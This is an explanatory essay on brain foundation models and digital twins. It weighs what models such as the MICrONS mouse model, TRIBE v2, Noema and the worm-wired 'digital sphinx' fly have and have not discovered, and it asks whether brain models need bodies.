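Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, which covered about 66,000 of the 135,000 neurons. They then froze the core and fitted only the other three parts for each of four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of natural video. As a control, they trained all four parts from scratch on the same recordings.

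Each model's score was the correlation between its predictions and the recorded activity, divided by the noise ceiling. With the shared core, every new mouse's model passed a median score of 0.65 on unseen natural videos after less than 30 minutes of training data. The models trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes of data to pass the same score.

### Testing the model on dots and stripes

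The new mice also saw still photographs, drifting patches of stripes, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of randomly moving dots. No part of the model had trained on any of these, but the shared core helped with all of them. For the drifting stripes, the model needed 16 minutes of natural video to reach a score of 0.55, while the control models needed more than an hour.

Wang and colleagues then measured which angle and which place on the screen each of roughly 30,000 neurons preferred, both in three living mice and in the models of those mice. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference for an angle in the model, the preferred angle typically differed by 4 degrees between model and animal. With a looser threshold that included 43% of the neurons, the typical difference was 7 degrees. These figures don't cover the other 57%, whose preferences were weaker in the model.

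Hubel and Wiesel had already discovered that neurons in the visual cortex prefer particular angles, so the model only recovered that finding. But nobody knew which angle a given neuron in a given mouse preferred. The model predicted this from natural video alone, and the recordings confirmed its predictions for thousands of neurons. These facts were new but small, and none of them is a new principle.

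### Reading anatomy from activity

The MICrONS project allowed a harder test of the model, using data from one mouse. After recording the activity of more than 70,000 of its neurons, the consortium cut a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex into thin slices and imaged them with an electron microscope. The images show the shapes of about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses. With a model of the mouse, researchers can simulate its responses to any number of new films, even after its death.

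Wang and colleagues attached the frozen core to these neurons and fitted a readout for each. The fitted positions *x* and *y* reproduced the known map of the visual field across the cortex, including its reversal at the border of V1. Training had given the model no information about where a neuron sat in the tissue. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* reports that TRIBE v2 has no comparable map. The difference is probably due to the mouse model's use of location.

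The researchers call each neuron's 512 weights its functional barcode. They trained a simple classifier to guess a neuron's anatomy from the barcode.

| What the classifier identified | Options | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual area | 4 | 68% | 25% |
| Type of excitatory cell | 11 | 32% | 9% |

The classifier learned the cell types from neurons that anatomists had already labelled, so the brain model did not find them by itself. The result does show that weights fitted only to activity contain some information about a neuron's shape and position.

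Wang and colleagues also considered whether the barcode could have reflected noise, since the cell types lie at different depths and the microscope's signal gets noisier with depth. A classifier that used depth and the barcode performed significantly better than one that used only depth (*p* < 10⁻⁹), so depth can't be the whole explanation. The *p*-value doesn't show how much the barcode adds, however, because in a large sample even a slight improvement can produce a value that small.

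### A rule about which neurons connect

The best candidate for a discovery is in a companion paper. Biologists already knew that neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice connect more often if they respond to similar things. They did not know whether this held across the cortex's layers and areas, or which kind of similarity mattered. Two neurons can respond alike because they prefer the same feature, such as a vertical edge, or because they respond to the same part of the scene. Responses to an ordinary film mix the two, but the model represents them separately, with the feature in **w** and the location in *x* and *y*.

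Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, started from 148 neurons whose axons (outgoing fibres) they had checked and extended by hand. These neurons connected to 4,811 others with known responses. The researchers ran the model on 250 new ten-second clips and correlated the predicted responses of each pair of neurons. They had confirmed in a separate group of mice that such correlations matched measured ones.

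An axon may grow towards a region full of similar neurons, in which case its partners would resemble it even if it connected at random to the neurons it met there. To control for this, Ding and colleagues compared the partners with bystanders, neurons that came within five thousandths of a millimetre of the axon but formed no synapse with it. Bystanders are common because, in the primary visual cortex, a millimetre of such closeness yields only about one synapse.

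Connected neurons responded more alike than unconnected ones, both within and between areas, including on the feedback paths from higher areas to the primary one. After the researchers accounted for how close the neurons were to each other, a shared preference for a feature helped predict synapses, but a shared preference for a place did not. They also found that neurons receiving signals from the same cell resemble each other more than their individual resemblance to that cell would predict.

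This comes close to the full standard. The model was trained only on activity, and the synapses were mapped separately with an electron microscope, so those data could have contradicted the rule. The result also partly answers the worry about Borges's map, because a network with a great many parameters helped people find a rule that can be stated in one sentence. Still, people chose the question and used the model as a measuring instrument. The rule came from the readout, which its designers had deliberately made easy to interpret, and what happens inside the core is still unclear.

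The wiring data also come from a single mouse, and they don't show whether similar neurons are more likely to connect or connected neurons become similar. To explore what the wiring might be for, Ding and colleagues trained artificial recurrent networks on a simple classification task. The networks developed both patterns of wiring, and cutting connections between similar units harmed their performance more than cutting random ones. This is a reason to suspect that the wiring matters for what the cortex does, but nobody has yet tested that by cutting those connections in a mouse.

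### Why a core trained on some mice works for others

All of this depends on a core trained on eight mice also working in other mice. The likely reason it does is that animals share collective patterns of activity, as The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues. When monkeys compare two stimuli that appear one after the other, for example, all the neurons in the prefrontal cortex take part in both the patterns for what appeared and the patterns for when. Similarly, preparing and carrying out a movement involve the same neurons in the motor cortex.

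In its simplest form, the idea is

activity of neuron *i* at time *t* ≈ *a*(*i*, 1) × *z*(1, *t*) + *a*(*i*, 2) × *z*(2, *t*) + …

where each *z* is a shared pattern and each *a* is the neuron's share in it. If ten patterns account for most of the activity, a thousand neurons are a thousand different mixtures of the same ten. Recording another thousand changes the *a*'s and leaves the *z*'s alone. Because the patterns recur in animals that perform the same movements or explore the same surroundings, a model that has learned them from some animals needs only new mixtures for the next one. The core and readout of the mouse model divide the work in roughly this way.

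Transfer between mice is therefore evidence that their visual cortices have much in common, including the features that single neurons respond to. It is weaker evidence about how much of the core is specific to mice. The shared core trained on 900 minutes of recordings and the control models on 76 at most, and some of the shared core's features may be ones that any system would learn from natural scenes. A core trained on the same videos without brain recordings would have been a useful further control.

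The essay's author compares the shared patterns to the letters and grammar of a language. Someone could learn which letters tend to follow which without knowing why the language has those letters or what a sentence means. Similarly, a model can use the patterns without accounting for how synapses produce them or how they lead to behaviour. The author asks whether the patterns map onto definite groups of neurons and takes the cell-type result as a sign that they do, though at 32% accuracy the sign is modest. The mice only watched a screen, so the results don't show whether the model's core would also work for an animal using its vision to do something.

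### Images that separate two human visual areas

The usual way to test a model's finding in people is a new scan, because researchers can't dissect a volunteer's brain. Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*. They first used 7-tesla scans of eight people, who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, to train a separate encoding model for each of eight visual areas in each person. In the voxels with a reasonably clear signal, the models accounted for 78% of the explainable variance in V1 and 53% in V4. On artificial images the figures fell to 61% and 39%.

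The researchers used the models to predict every participant's response to all 73,000 photographs in the collection, then searched for pictures that would make V1 and V4 respond alike or differently. The models predicted that pictures full of fine detail, such as foliage, would activate V1 strongly and V4 weakly, and that pictures of a few objects on a plain background, such as an aeroplane in the sky, would do the reverse. To strip away irrelevant content, the researchers also evolved artificial images, first to produce the desired responses and then to keep producing them as their compressed file size shrank. The images designed to favour V1 ended up as fine, uniform texture, while those designed to favour V4 kept small object-like shapes.

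They then scanned six new people while showing them four sets of photographs, chosen to raise the responses of both V1 and V4, lower both, or raise one and lower the other. This made eight predictions, of which seven held. The pictures chosen to raise V4's response and lower V1's did lower V1's, but they did not reliably raise V4's. This failure is awkward because those pictures were supposed to show what V4 responds to and V1 does not.

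The researchers made two more predictions about the pattern of activity across voxels, and both held. One set of photographs made the patterns in V1 and V4 similar, and many of those photographs had empty sky in the upper half. In the models, the sky reduced activity in both areas, in the voxels that respond to the upper part of the scene. The patterns were similar because both areas have a map of the visual field.

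Gifford and colleagues note that earlier studies had already found V1's preference for fine detail and V4's for object-like shapes. They used the models to find specific pictures that would make the two areas respond differently, and most of those predictions held up when tested. Their broader claims, such as that areas share less the further apart they are in the visual hierarchy, are newer but rest mainly on predicted responses. Those results reappeared with other collections of images and, for the early areas, with models trained on a second dataset, but the researchers tested only one pair of areas in new volunteers.

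Other researchers have made predictions with models without testing them in a brain. *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain* describes a search for images that would most activate each patch of cortex. The search found regions that seem to respond to complicated combinations of concepts. The validation was entirely in silico, and the paper offers the results as hypotheses for future fMRI experiments. Calling them hypotheses is fair, since Gifford and colleagues had accurate models and still got one prediction in eight wrong.

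### Has TRIBE v2 predicted anything new?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used new recordings to confirm a finding that TRIBE v2 predicted first. Nasirzadeh Orang and While compared the model with an old experiment, Benchetrit and colleagues used its predictions to train decoders, and Bracher and colleagues worked only with predicted activity.

The closest thing to a new finding is d'Ascoli and colleagues' map of where the brain combines the senses, based on which inputs predict activity at each point. Text and audio overlapped in the upper temporal lobe, and video and audio overlapped in much of the visual cortex and the hippocampus. The pattern varied somewhat among the four viewers of *Friends*. D'Ascoli and colleagues write in the abstract that TRIBE v2 "reveals the fine-grained topography of multisensory integration", but the map comes from four people whose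 recordings also trained the model, and no new experiment has tested it.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Volunteers could see a film without its sound, hear the sound without the picture, and then get both. At each point in the brain, the researchers would calculate

response to both − response to picture − response to sound

If separate groups of neurons handled sights and sounds, their responses would roughly add up and the result would be near zero. A result clearly different from zero in the places on the map, but not elsewhere, would support the claim that those places combine the senses.

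The lack of a confirmed discovery is only weak evidence against TRIBE v2. It was released eight months ago, which is a short time to design an fMRI study, get ethical approval, scan people and publish. So far, the model's scientific record consists of known findings it has reproduced, some it has failed to reproduce, and hypotheses.

### Noema and the effect of one region on another

Medicine would benefit most from discoveries about what happens when someone interferes with the brain itself. Adeli (2026) presents *Noema*, a model of the human visual system that can simulate such interference. The model predicts each region's activity in response to an image. If a researcher then alters the predicted activity in one region, the model predicts new responses in the others, which TRIBE v2 does not do.

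Adeli had no recordings of people whose visual areas had been experimentally disturbed, so Adeli used existing scans of people who saw the same images several times. A region's response to the same image varies between viewings, and when one region responds more than usual, others often do too. When Adeli perturbed Noema and a simple linear model (ridge regression) in the same way, Noema's altered responses reproduced these correlations better.

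Matching the correlations is a reasonable first check, but it can't show how one region affects another. Suppose the activity of regions A and B correlates at 0.5 across repeated viewings of an image. At least three causal arrangements would produce that correlation.

| Arrangement | Equations | Effect on B of raising A by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A drives B | *B* = ½*A* + noise | Rises by 1 |
| B drives A | *A* = ½*B* + noise | None |
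| Something else, *C*, drives both | *A* = *C* + noise, *B* = *C* + noise | None |

With the right amounts of noise, the recordings would look the same in all three cases. On viewings when *A* was 2 above its average, *B* would be 1 above its own. In the notation for prediction and control, *E*[*B* | *A*] is identical in every row, while *E*[*B* | do(*A*)] is not. If *A* were raised by 2, a model that had learned the correlations perfectly would predict a rise of 1 in *B*, which would be right only in the first row. In a scanner, *C* could be alertness, breathing or a third region. Adeli describes all of Noema's abilities as conditional predictions, so altering a region in the model probably shows something closer to what usually accompanies such activity than to what it causes.

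More data of the same kind would not solve this. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) uses a simulation to make a related point about models that forecast how activity develops. In a simple version,

next state = *M* × present state + *G* × stimulation

where *M* describes how activity develops by itself and *G* how strongly an outside stimulus affects it. While nobody stimulates the brain, the second term is zero and *G* leaves no trace in the recordings. Two brains with the same *M* and different *G* would look identical until someone applied a pulse. The paper points out that researchers mostly evaluate human EEG and fMRI foundation models by having them fill in missing signals, forecast the next moments or classify recordings, and none of these tasks depends on *G*.

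Gifford and colleagues intervened by choosing which pictures people saw, so their experiment supports causal claims about how a picture affects V1 and V4, but not about how V1 affects V4. The monkey experiments with synthetic images have the same limit. To test Noema's forecasts of how one region affects another, researchers would have to stimulate a region directly, perhaps with magnetic pulses during a scan, and compare the changes elsewhere with the forecast. Adeli suggests using Noema to screen hypotheses about how regions interact. Even for screening, a laboratory would need some results from real stimulation, because it can't work out from the correlations how often the forecasts would be right.

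## Whether a model of the brain must include a body

The second question in Brunton and Mineault's exchange, as The Transmitter reported it, is whether understanding the brain also requires a model of the body. Most of the human recordings behind brain foundation models come from volunteers in fMRI scanners, who have to lie still because head movements spoil the images, and who can't change the film they are watching.

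In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) make the case for the body, writing that animal intelligence "emerges from dynamic interactions between the nervous system and the body". Mineault also sees a place for the body, since the 2024 paper he wrote with Zanichelli and colleagues proposes building embodied digital twins. It is harder to say how much a model can explain without a body.

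### The argument for a body

The essay on embodiment in The Transmitter gives the general argument. Applied to models of people watching films, it comes to this:

1. Brains evolved together with bodies, and their ultimate purpose is to coordinate movement.
2. A brain receives information only through the body's senses and acts only through muscles and other organs, so what an animal senses next depends partly on what it has just done.
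3. To know what a pattern of activity is for, one therefore has to know how it changes the body and what the body senses.
4. A model fitted to people who only watch contains none of these effects, so it misses what the activity is for.

A simple example shows the force of the third step. Suppose that a gust of wind would turn a flying insect 10 degrees off course, and that one of its neurons steers against any turn it senses. Ignoring delays,

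sensed turn = gust + steering

steering = −9 × sensed turn

Together these give a sensed turn of 1 degree, because the steering cancels the other 9. If an experimenter instead holds the insect still and shows it a 10-degree turn on a screen, steering no longer affects what the insect sees, so the neuron senses the full 10 degrees and signals a correction of 90. A model fitted to these recordings would learn the correct rule, −9 times the sensed turn, but it would not show that the rule keeps the insect on course. The same rule would make every turn worse if the neuron drove the muscles of the opposite wing.

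The example also shows a limit of the argument, because a biologist who knows how the wings work can model the neuron on its own and add the first equation later. The essay concedes this point. It describes brains as highly modular and says that studying parts in isolation has undeniable value, as long as somebody eventually joins them up. The best places to divide a model are bottlenecks. In the retina, for instance, only one class of cell sends signals on to the image-forming parts of the brain, so researchers can model everything before that point separately.

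Few neurons connect a fruit fly's brain to its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps, Kim and colleagues (2026) count about 140,000 neurons in the brain and 20,000 in the cord, but only about 3,100, or 2% of the total, that connect the two. Having so few connections makes it seem reasonable to model the brain separately, but such a model would leave out much of what controls the fly's legs. The 2025 version of the study reports that the cells that drive muscles and organs respond mainly to sensory cells in the same part of the body, so much of a leg's control is a loop between the leg and the cord.

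Some behaviour doesn't need neurons. The essay describes a video of a dead trout that undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock, as a skilful swimmer would. Water swirling off the rock bends the trout's flexible body in a way that pushes it forward. A network trained on recordings and videos of live trout could learn to control swimming by a method quite different from the fish's, and might lead researchers to credit the brain with work that the body does.

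The essay's point about feedback is less specific to bodies. Most of the inputs to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, come from places other than the retina, including the visual cortex, according to the essay. This is a good objection to models like TRIBE v2 in which no brain region affects another. But a modeller could add those connections without including a body.

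The first premise is also easier to accept as a claim about evolution than as a guide to modelling. People lying motionless in a scanner can follow a complicated story, and so can many people who are too paralysed to move or speak. They learned language with the help of a body and still need ears to hear the story, but that doesn't mean a model of an adult's language areas has to simulate limbs.

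### TRIBE v2 as a passive observer

d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer. It receives a picture, a soundtrack and words, but no touch, balance, smell, pain or hunger. Its only output is brain activity, so it can't represent a decision to look away or press a button, and it has no input for the task instructions that were missing in the chart study.

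Even film viewers are not entirely passive. People move their eyes about three times a second, so two people watching the same scene of *Friends* receive different images on their retinas. TRIBE v2 receives the same frames for both. It also averages its video features over the whole picture, so it could make little use of their eye movements even if it had them.

The MICrONS mouse model handles this better, because its inputs include the animal's eye position and running speed. A model can therefore include information about a body without simulating one. But running speed is only an input, so the model could not predict whether changing the activity of its neurons would make the mouse run faster, or what the mouse would then see.

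### Learning the body from data

Supporters of large models can reply that a body is one more thing for a network to learn. An essay in The Transmitter on why neural foundation models work presents this reply in terms of "transformations". The body converts commands from the brain into movements, and movements into new sensations. In principle, a network can learn to imitate any such conversion from enough recordings of neural activity and behaviour.

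The essay's author suspects that this may require too much data to be practical. A command from the motor cortex passes through circuits in the spinal cord and then motor neurons before anything moves. What happens on the way depends on attention, engagement, the state of the body and perhaps the animal's development and lifelong experience.

How much data this would take depends on how these factors combine. Suppose there are six factors, each with ten levels, and a model needs ten minutes of recordings for each situation. If every combination has its own effect, recording all million combinations would take about 167,000 hours, twelve times what Stanford plans to collect. If the effects of the factors add up, ten minutes at each of the 60 levels would be enough, or ten hours in total. Real brains are probably somewhere between these extremes. Experimenters also can't vary some of the factors,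 such as a volunteer's childhood.

The kind of data also matters. Recordings from an insect held in front of a screen can show how its neuron responds to a turn, but not how steering changes the next turn. Recordings of people watching films have the same gap, apart from the effects of eye movements, and more hours of them would not fill it. Filling it requires recording brains while people or animals act. According to the essay, this difficulty has already led some researchers to work on foundation models of the whole loop between brain, body and world.

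Modellers can also reduce the amount of data they need by programming a body from the known laws of mechanics, instead of making a network learn one from brain recordings. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz, Merel and colleagues (2025) built a simulated fly from 67 rigid parts. They trained an artificial network to control it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself towards those that score higher. The network scored well when it moved like a real fly, and it learned to walk and to fly. However, it had none of a fly's wiring. Many researchers would like to replace such a network with a connectome, which for a fly can show individual neurons and synapses.

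### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In early 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, and released a video of it controlling a simulated fly. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company had used reinforcement learning to join a model of the fly's body, a connectome of its brain and a model of part of its visual system. About two weeks later, Brunton and three colleagues at the University of Washington responded with a simulated fly that had the wrong brain. *eLife* published their work with public reviews in August.

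Brunton and colleagues used the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. They set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, and used the chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. They connected this simulated nervous system to the simulated fly that Vaxenburg and colleagues had built.

| Stage | What happens | What determines it |
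|---|---|---|
| The fly's sensors | 148 sensors report the angles of the legs and body and how fast they are changing | The simulated body |
| From fly to worm | A mixture of these signals goes to the worm's 82 sensory neurons | Chance |
| The worm's nervous system | Activity spreads through the 302 neurons | The worm's connectome |
| From worm to fly | An artificial network converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators that turn the leg joints | Reinforcement learning |

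Only the last stage learned, through training that rewarded it for copying the joint movements of real walking flies. The resulting "digital sphinx" walked very realistically, with its legs properly coordinated.

Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless. Worms have no legs and move by wriggling, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total. The simulated worm neurons were active while the fly walked, but no one can interpret their activity, because a neuron that detects chemicals in a real worm might be receiving the angle of a knee in the model. The researchers conclude that a model can reproduce behaviour accurately without accurately representing the biology.

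They explain the success by comparing the worm to the fixed part of a reservoir computer. In reservoir computing, a network with random, unchanging connections turns its input into many different signals, and training only has to find a useful way to combine them. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons provide enough variety for this. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thought that any random network might have made Eon's fly walk too. The company hadn't published detailed methods, so he could not tell whether its model was more accurate than a random one.

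Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, largely accepted the criticism. He agreed that the fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model instead. Eon itself calls the activity in the simulated visual system somewhat "decorative", because it has little influence on what the fly does. Grooming depends more on the fly's wiring. Virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, which trigger signals associated with grooming. If the connectome produces that response without training, grooming is better evidence for the model than walking is.

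Brunton was not neutral. Eon had approached her and her colleague John Tuthill about a collaboration that never happened, and she rushed to finish the paper after seeing the company's video. But the team has published its code, so anyone can check the result.

The sphinx is a problem for the view that adding a body turns a predictive model into an explanation. It had a detailed body, constant feedback from its legs and a real animal's wiring, but it explained nothing about worms or flies. Realistic behaviour was as weak a test of an explanation as accurate predictions of brain activity, and for much the same reason. In both the sphinx and TRIBE v2, the trained part can compensate for many flaws in the fixed parts.

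This doesn't undermine the embodiment argument, which holds that a model needs a body, not that a body is enough. Brunton and colleagues remain optimistic about virtual animals. They want modellers to connect each simulated neuron to the muscle or sensor it serves in the real animal, and to work closely with experimenters. They think a model with imperfect parts can still be powerful if it makes predictions that are feasible to test by experiment.

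### What the reviewers wanted to know

The *eLife* editors called *The digital sphinx* valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but asked for more extensive analyses and a better description of the methods. In the three public reviews, the reviewers welcomed the paper's warning and questioned how much its experiment proves.

The main gap is that Brunton and colleagues did not test their claim that a randomly connected network could do the worm's job equally well. As controls, the first reviewer suggested replacing the worm with a random network, shuffling the worm's connections, or using some other simple system that changes over time. If all of these learned to walk as quickly and as well, the worm's wiring would be irrelevant. If they did worse, the wiring would be contributing something, and "meaningless" would be too strong.

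The other two reviewers suggested that the worm's circuits might have contributed a rhythm, which the trained network converted into steps. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, and flies are thought to walk with the help of central pattern generators, circuits that can produce a rhythm by themselves. Brunton and colleagues instead attribute the rhythm in the worm's neurons to the signals from the moving legs, which were themselves rhythmic. Cutting off those signals for a few steps would help to decide between the two explanations, because the worm's neurons would keep cycling only if they were producing the rhythm themselves.

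Walking may also be unusually easy to imitate. The third reviewer expected that a worm's connectome would be harder to adapt to behaviours such as navigating by sight. The first reviewer pointed out more broadly that nobody had measured how complex the imitation task was. Reproducing a short stretch of behaviour may take little computation, and if so, success would be unimpressive even for a model built entirely from biological data.

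The hardest question in the reviews is whether anything in the results would have shown that the model was wrong if its builders had not known that the brain was a worm's. Brunton and colleagues knew from the start, but a company or laboratory that puts a fly's connectome into a fly's body has no such obvious mismatch, and its model could walk just as well for equally bad reasons. The second reviewer wondered whether a meaningful solution, unlike the sphinx's, would use only a few neurons. Real brains often spread a task over many neurons too, so using few neurons is not a reliable sign of a meaningful solution.

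The first reviewer also doubted that adding more biology would be enough. Nobody knows which properties of neurons have to be measured or in how much detail, and the review cites the Blue Brain Project as a warning. This uncertainty makes it harder to follow Brunton and colleagues' advice to ground every part of a model in biology, though it doesn't weaken their advice to test predictions.

*Neuromechanical models deepen our understanding of animal motor control* (Ijspeert, 2026) presents body models as a way to test whether a proposed mechanism is sufficient to produce a behaviour. This works well if the modeller specifies the mechanism in advance and leaves little else free to adjust. In the sphinx, the worm's wiring plus a trained network was sufficient for walking, but the trained network may have been responsible for nearly all of the walking.

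A model without a body can also pass a stricter test. Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks*, point to models of the fly's visual system that use its connectome to set which neurons connect. One such model, with a handful of adjustable parameters, accurately predicted neurons' responses in dozens of experiments. Because so few parameters could not have compensated for the wrong wiring, the model's accuracy is much better evidence about the fly than realistic walking would be.

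### Networks that learn to use an arm

In their own experiment, Bu and colleagues modelled the motor cortex, where a body should matter most. They used a recurrent network of 100 units to control the six muscles of a simulated two-joint arm. The network receives the position of the hand and the length and speed of each muscle, so its output affects its later input.

Laboratory monkeys know how to reach for things before an experimenter teaches them a task. To imitate this, Bu and colleagues pretrained some networks to move the hand between many pairs of points. They trained the others only on the laboratory task. None of the training used brain recordings.

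The researchers then compared the networks with recordings from monkeys' motor cortex. For each system they estimated a matrix that predicts its next state from its present one. If **A** is the matrix for the network and **B** the matrix for the brain, the distance between them is

distance = ‖**A** − **QBQ**ᵀ‖ / (‖**A**‖ + ‖**B**‖)

where the double bars measure the size of a matrix. **Q** rotates one system to match the other as closely as possible, which is necessary because no unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron. The distance is 0 if activity develops in the same way in both systems, and it can't exceed 1.

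| Task | Pretrained on reaching | Trained only on the task |
|---|---|---|
| One reach from the centre to a target | 0.045 on average | 0.076 on average |
| Two reaches planned together | 0.067 to 0.100 | 0.025 and 0.049 |

For single reaches, pretraining reduced the distance by about 40%, although the pretrained networks had never practised the laboratory task. Networks that had practised on a grid of 25 points were closer to the brain than those that had practised on eight, with a distance of 0.032 compared with 0.052. Pretrained networks were also closer to the brain when a new target appeared as soon as the hand reached the previous one.

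The result reversed when the monkeys saw two targets at once and had to plan both movements before starting. Bu and colleagues conclude that the motor cortex plans such a sequence as a unit rather than joining two single reaches. Their training method could also explain the reversal. They taught the pretrained networks the double reach by adjusting only the part that processes instructions and freezing the recurrent part, whereas every part of the other networks could change. Freezing did no harm in the task with successive targets, but planning two movements at once may require more change. The comparison also relies on one set of recordings from 118 neurons.

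All the networks in the study controlled the same arm, so the study tested the value of broad experience with a body, not the value of having one. To test whether having a body matters, researchers could train an otherwise identical network to output the hand's path directly, with no muscles or joints, and see whether it resembled the motor cortex less. Bu and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks that controlled an arm developed different activity patterns from networks that controlled an eye. The body evidently changes what a network learns, but that alone doesn't show that the change makes the network more like a brain.

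A study that Brunton and colleagues cite comes closer to showing this. In 2024, Diego Aldarondo, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues trained a network to make a simulated rat copy the movements of real ones. The network's activity predicted the activity of neurons in the real rats' motor cortex and striatum, a deeper region involved in movement, better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did. The network had to learn what forces would move a body of that shape and weight, which a description of the movements leaves out. Like the sphinx, the simulated rat learned by imitation. But Aldarondo and colleagues also compared the network with neural recordings that weren't used to train it, which could have shown that it produced ratlike movements in a different way from a rat's brain.
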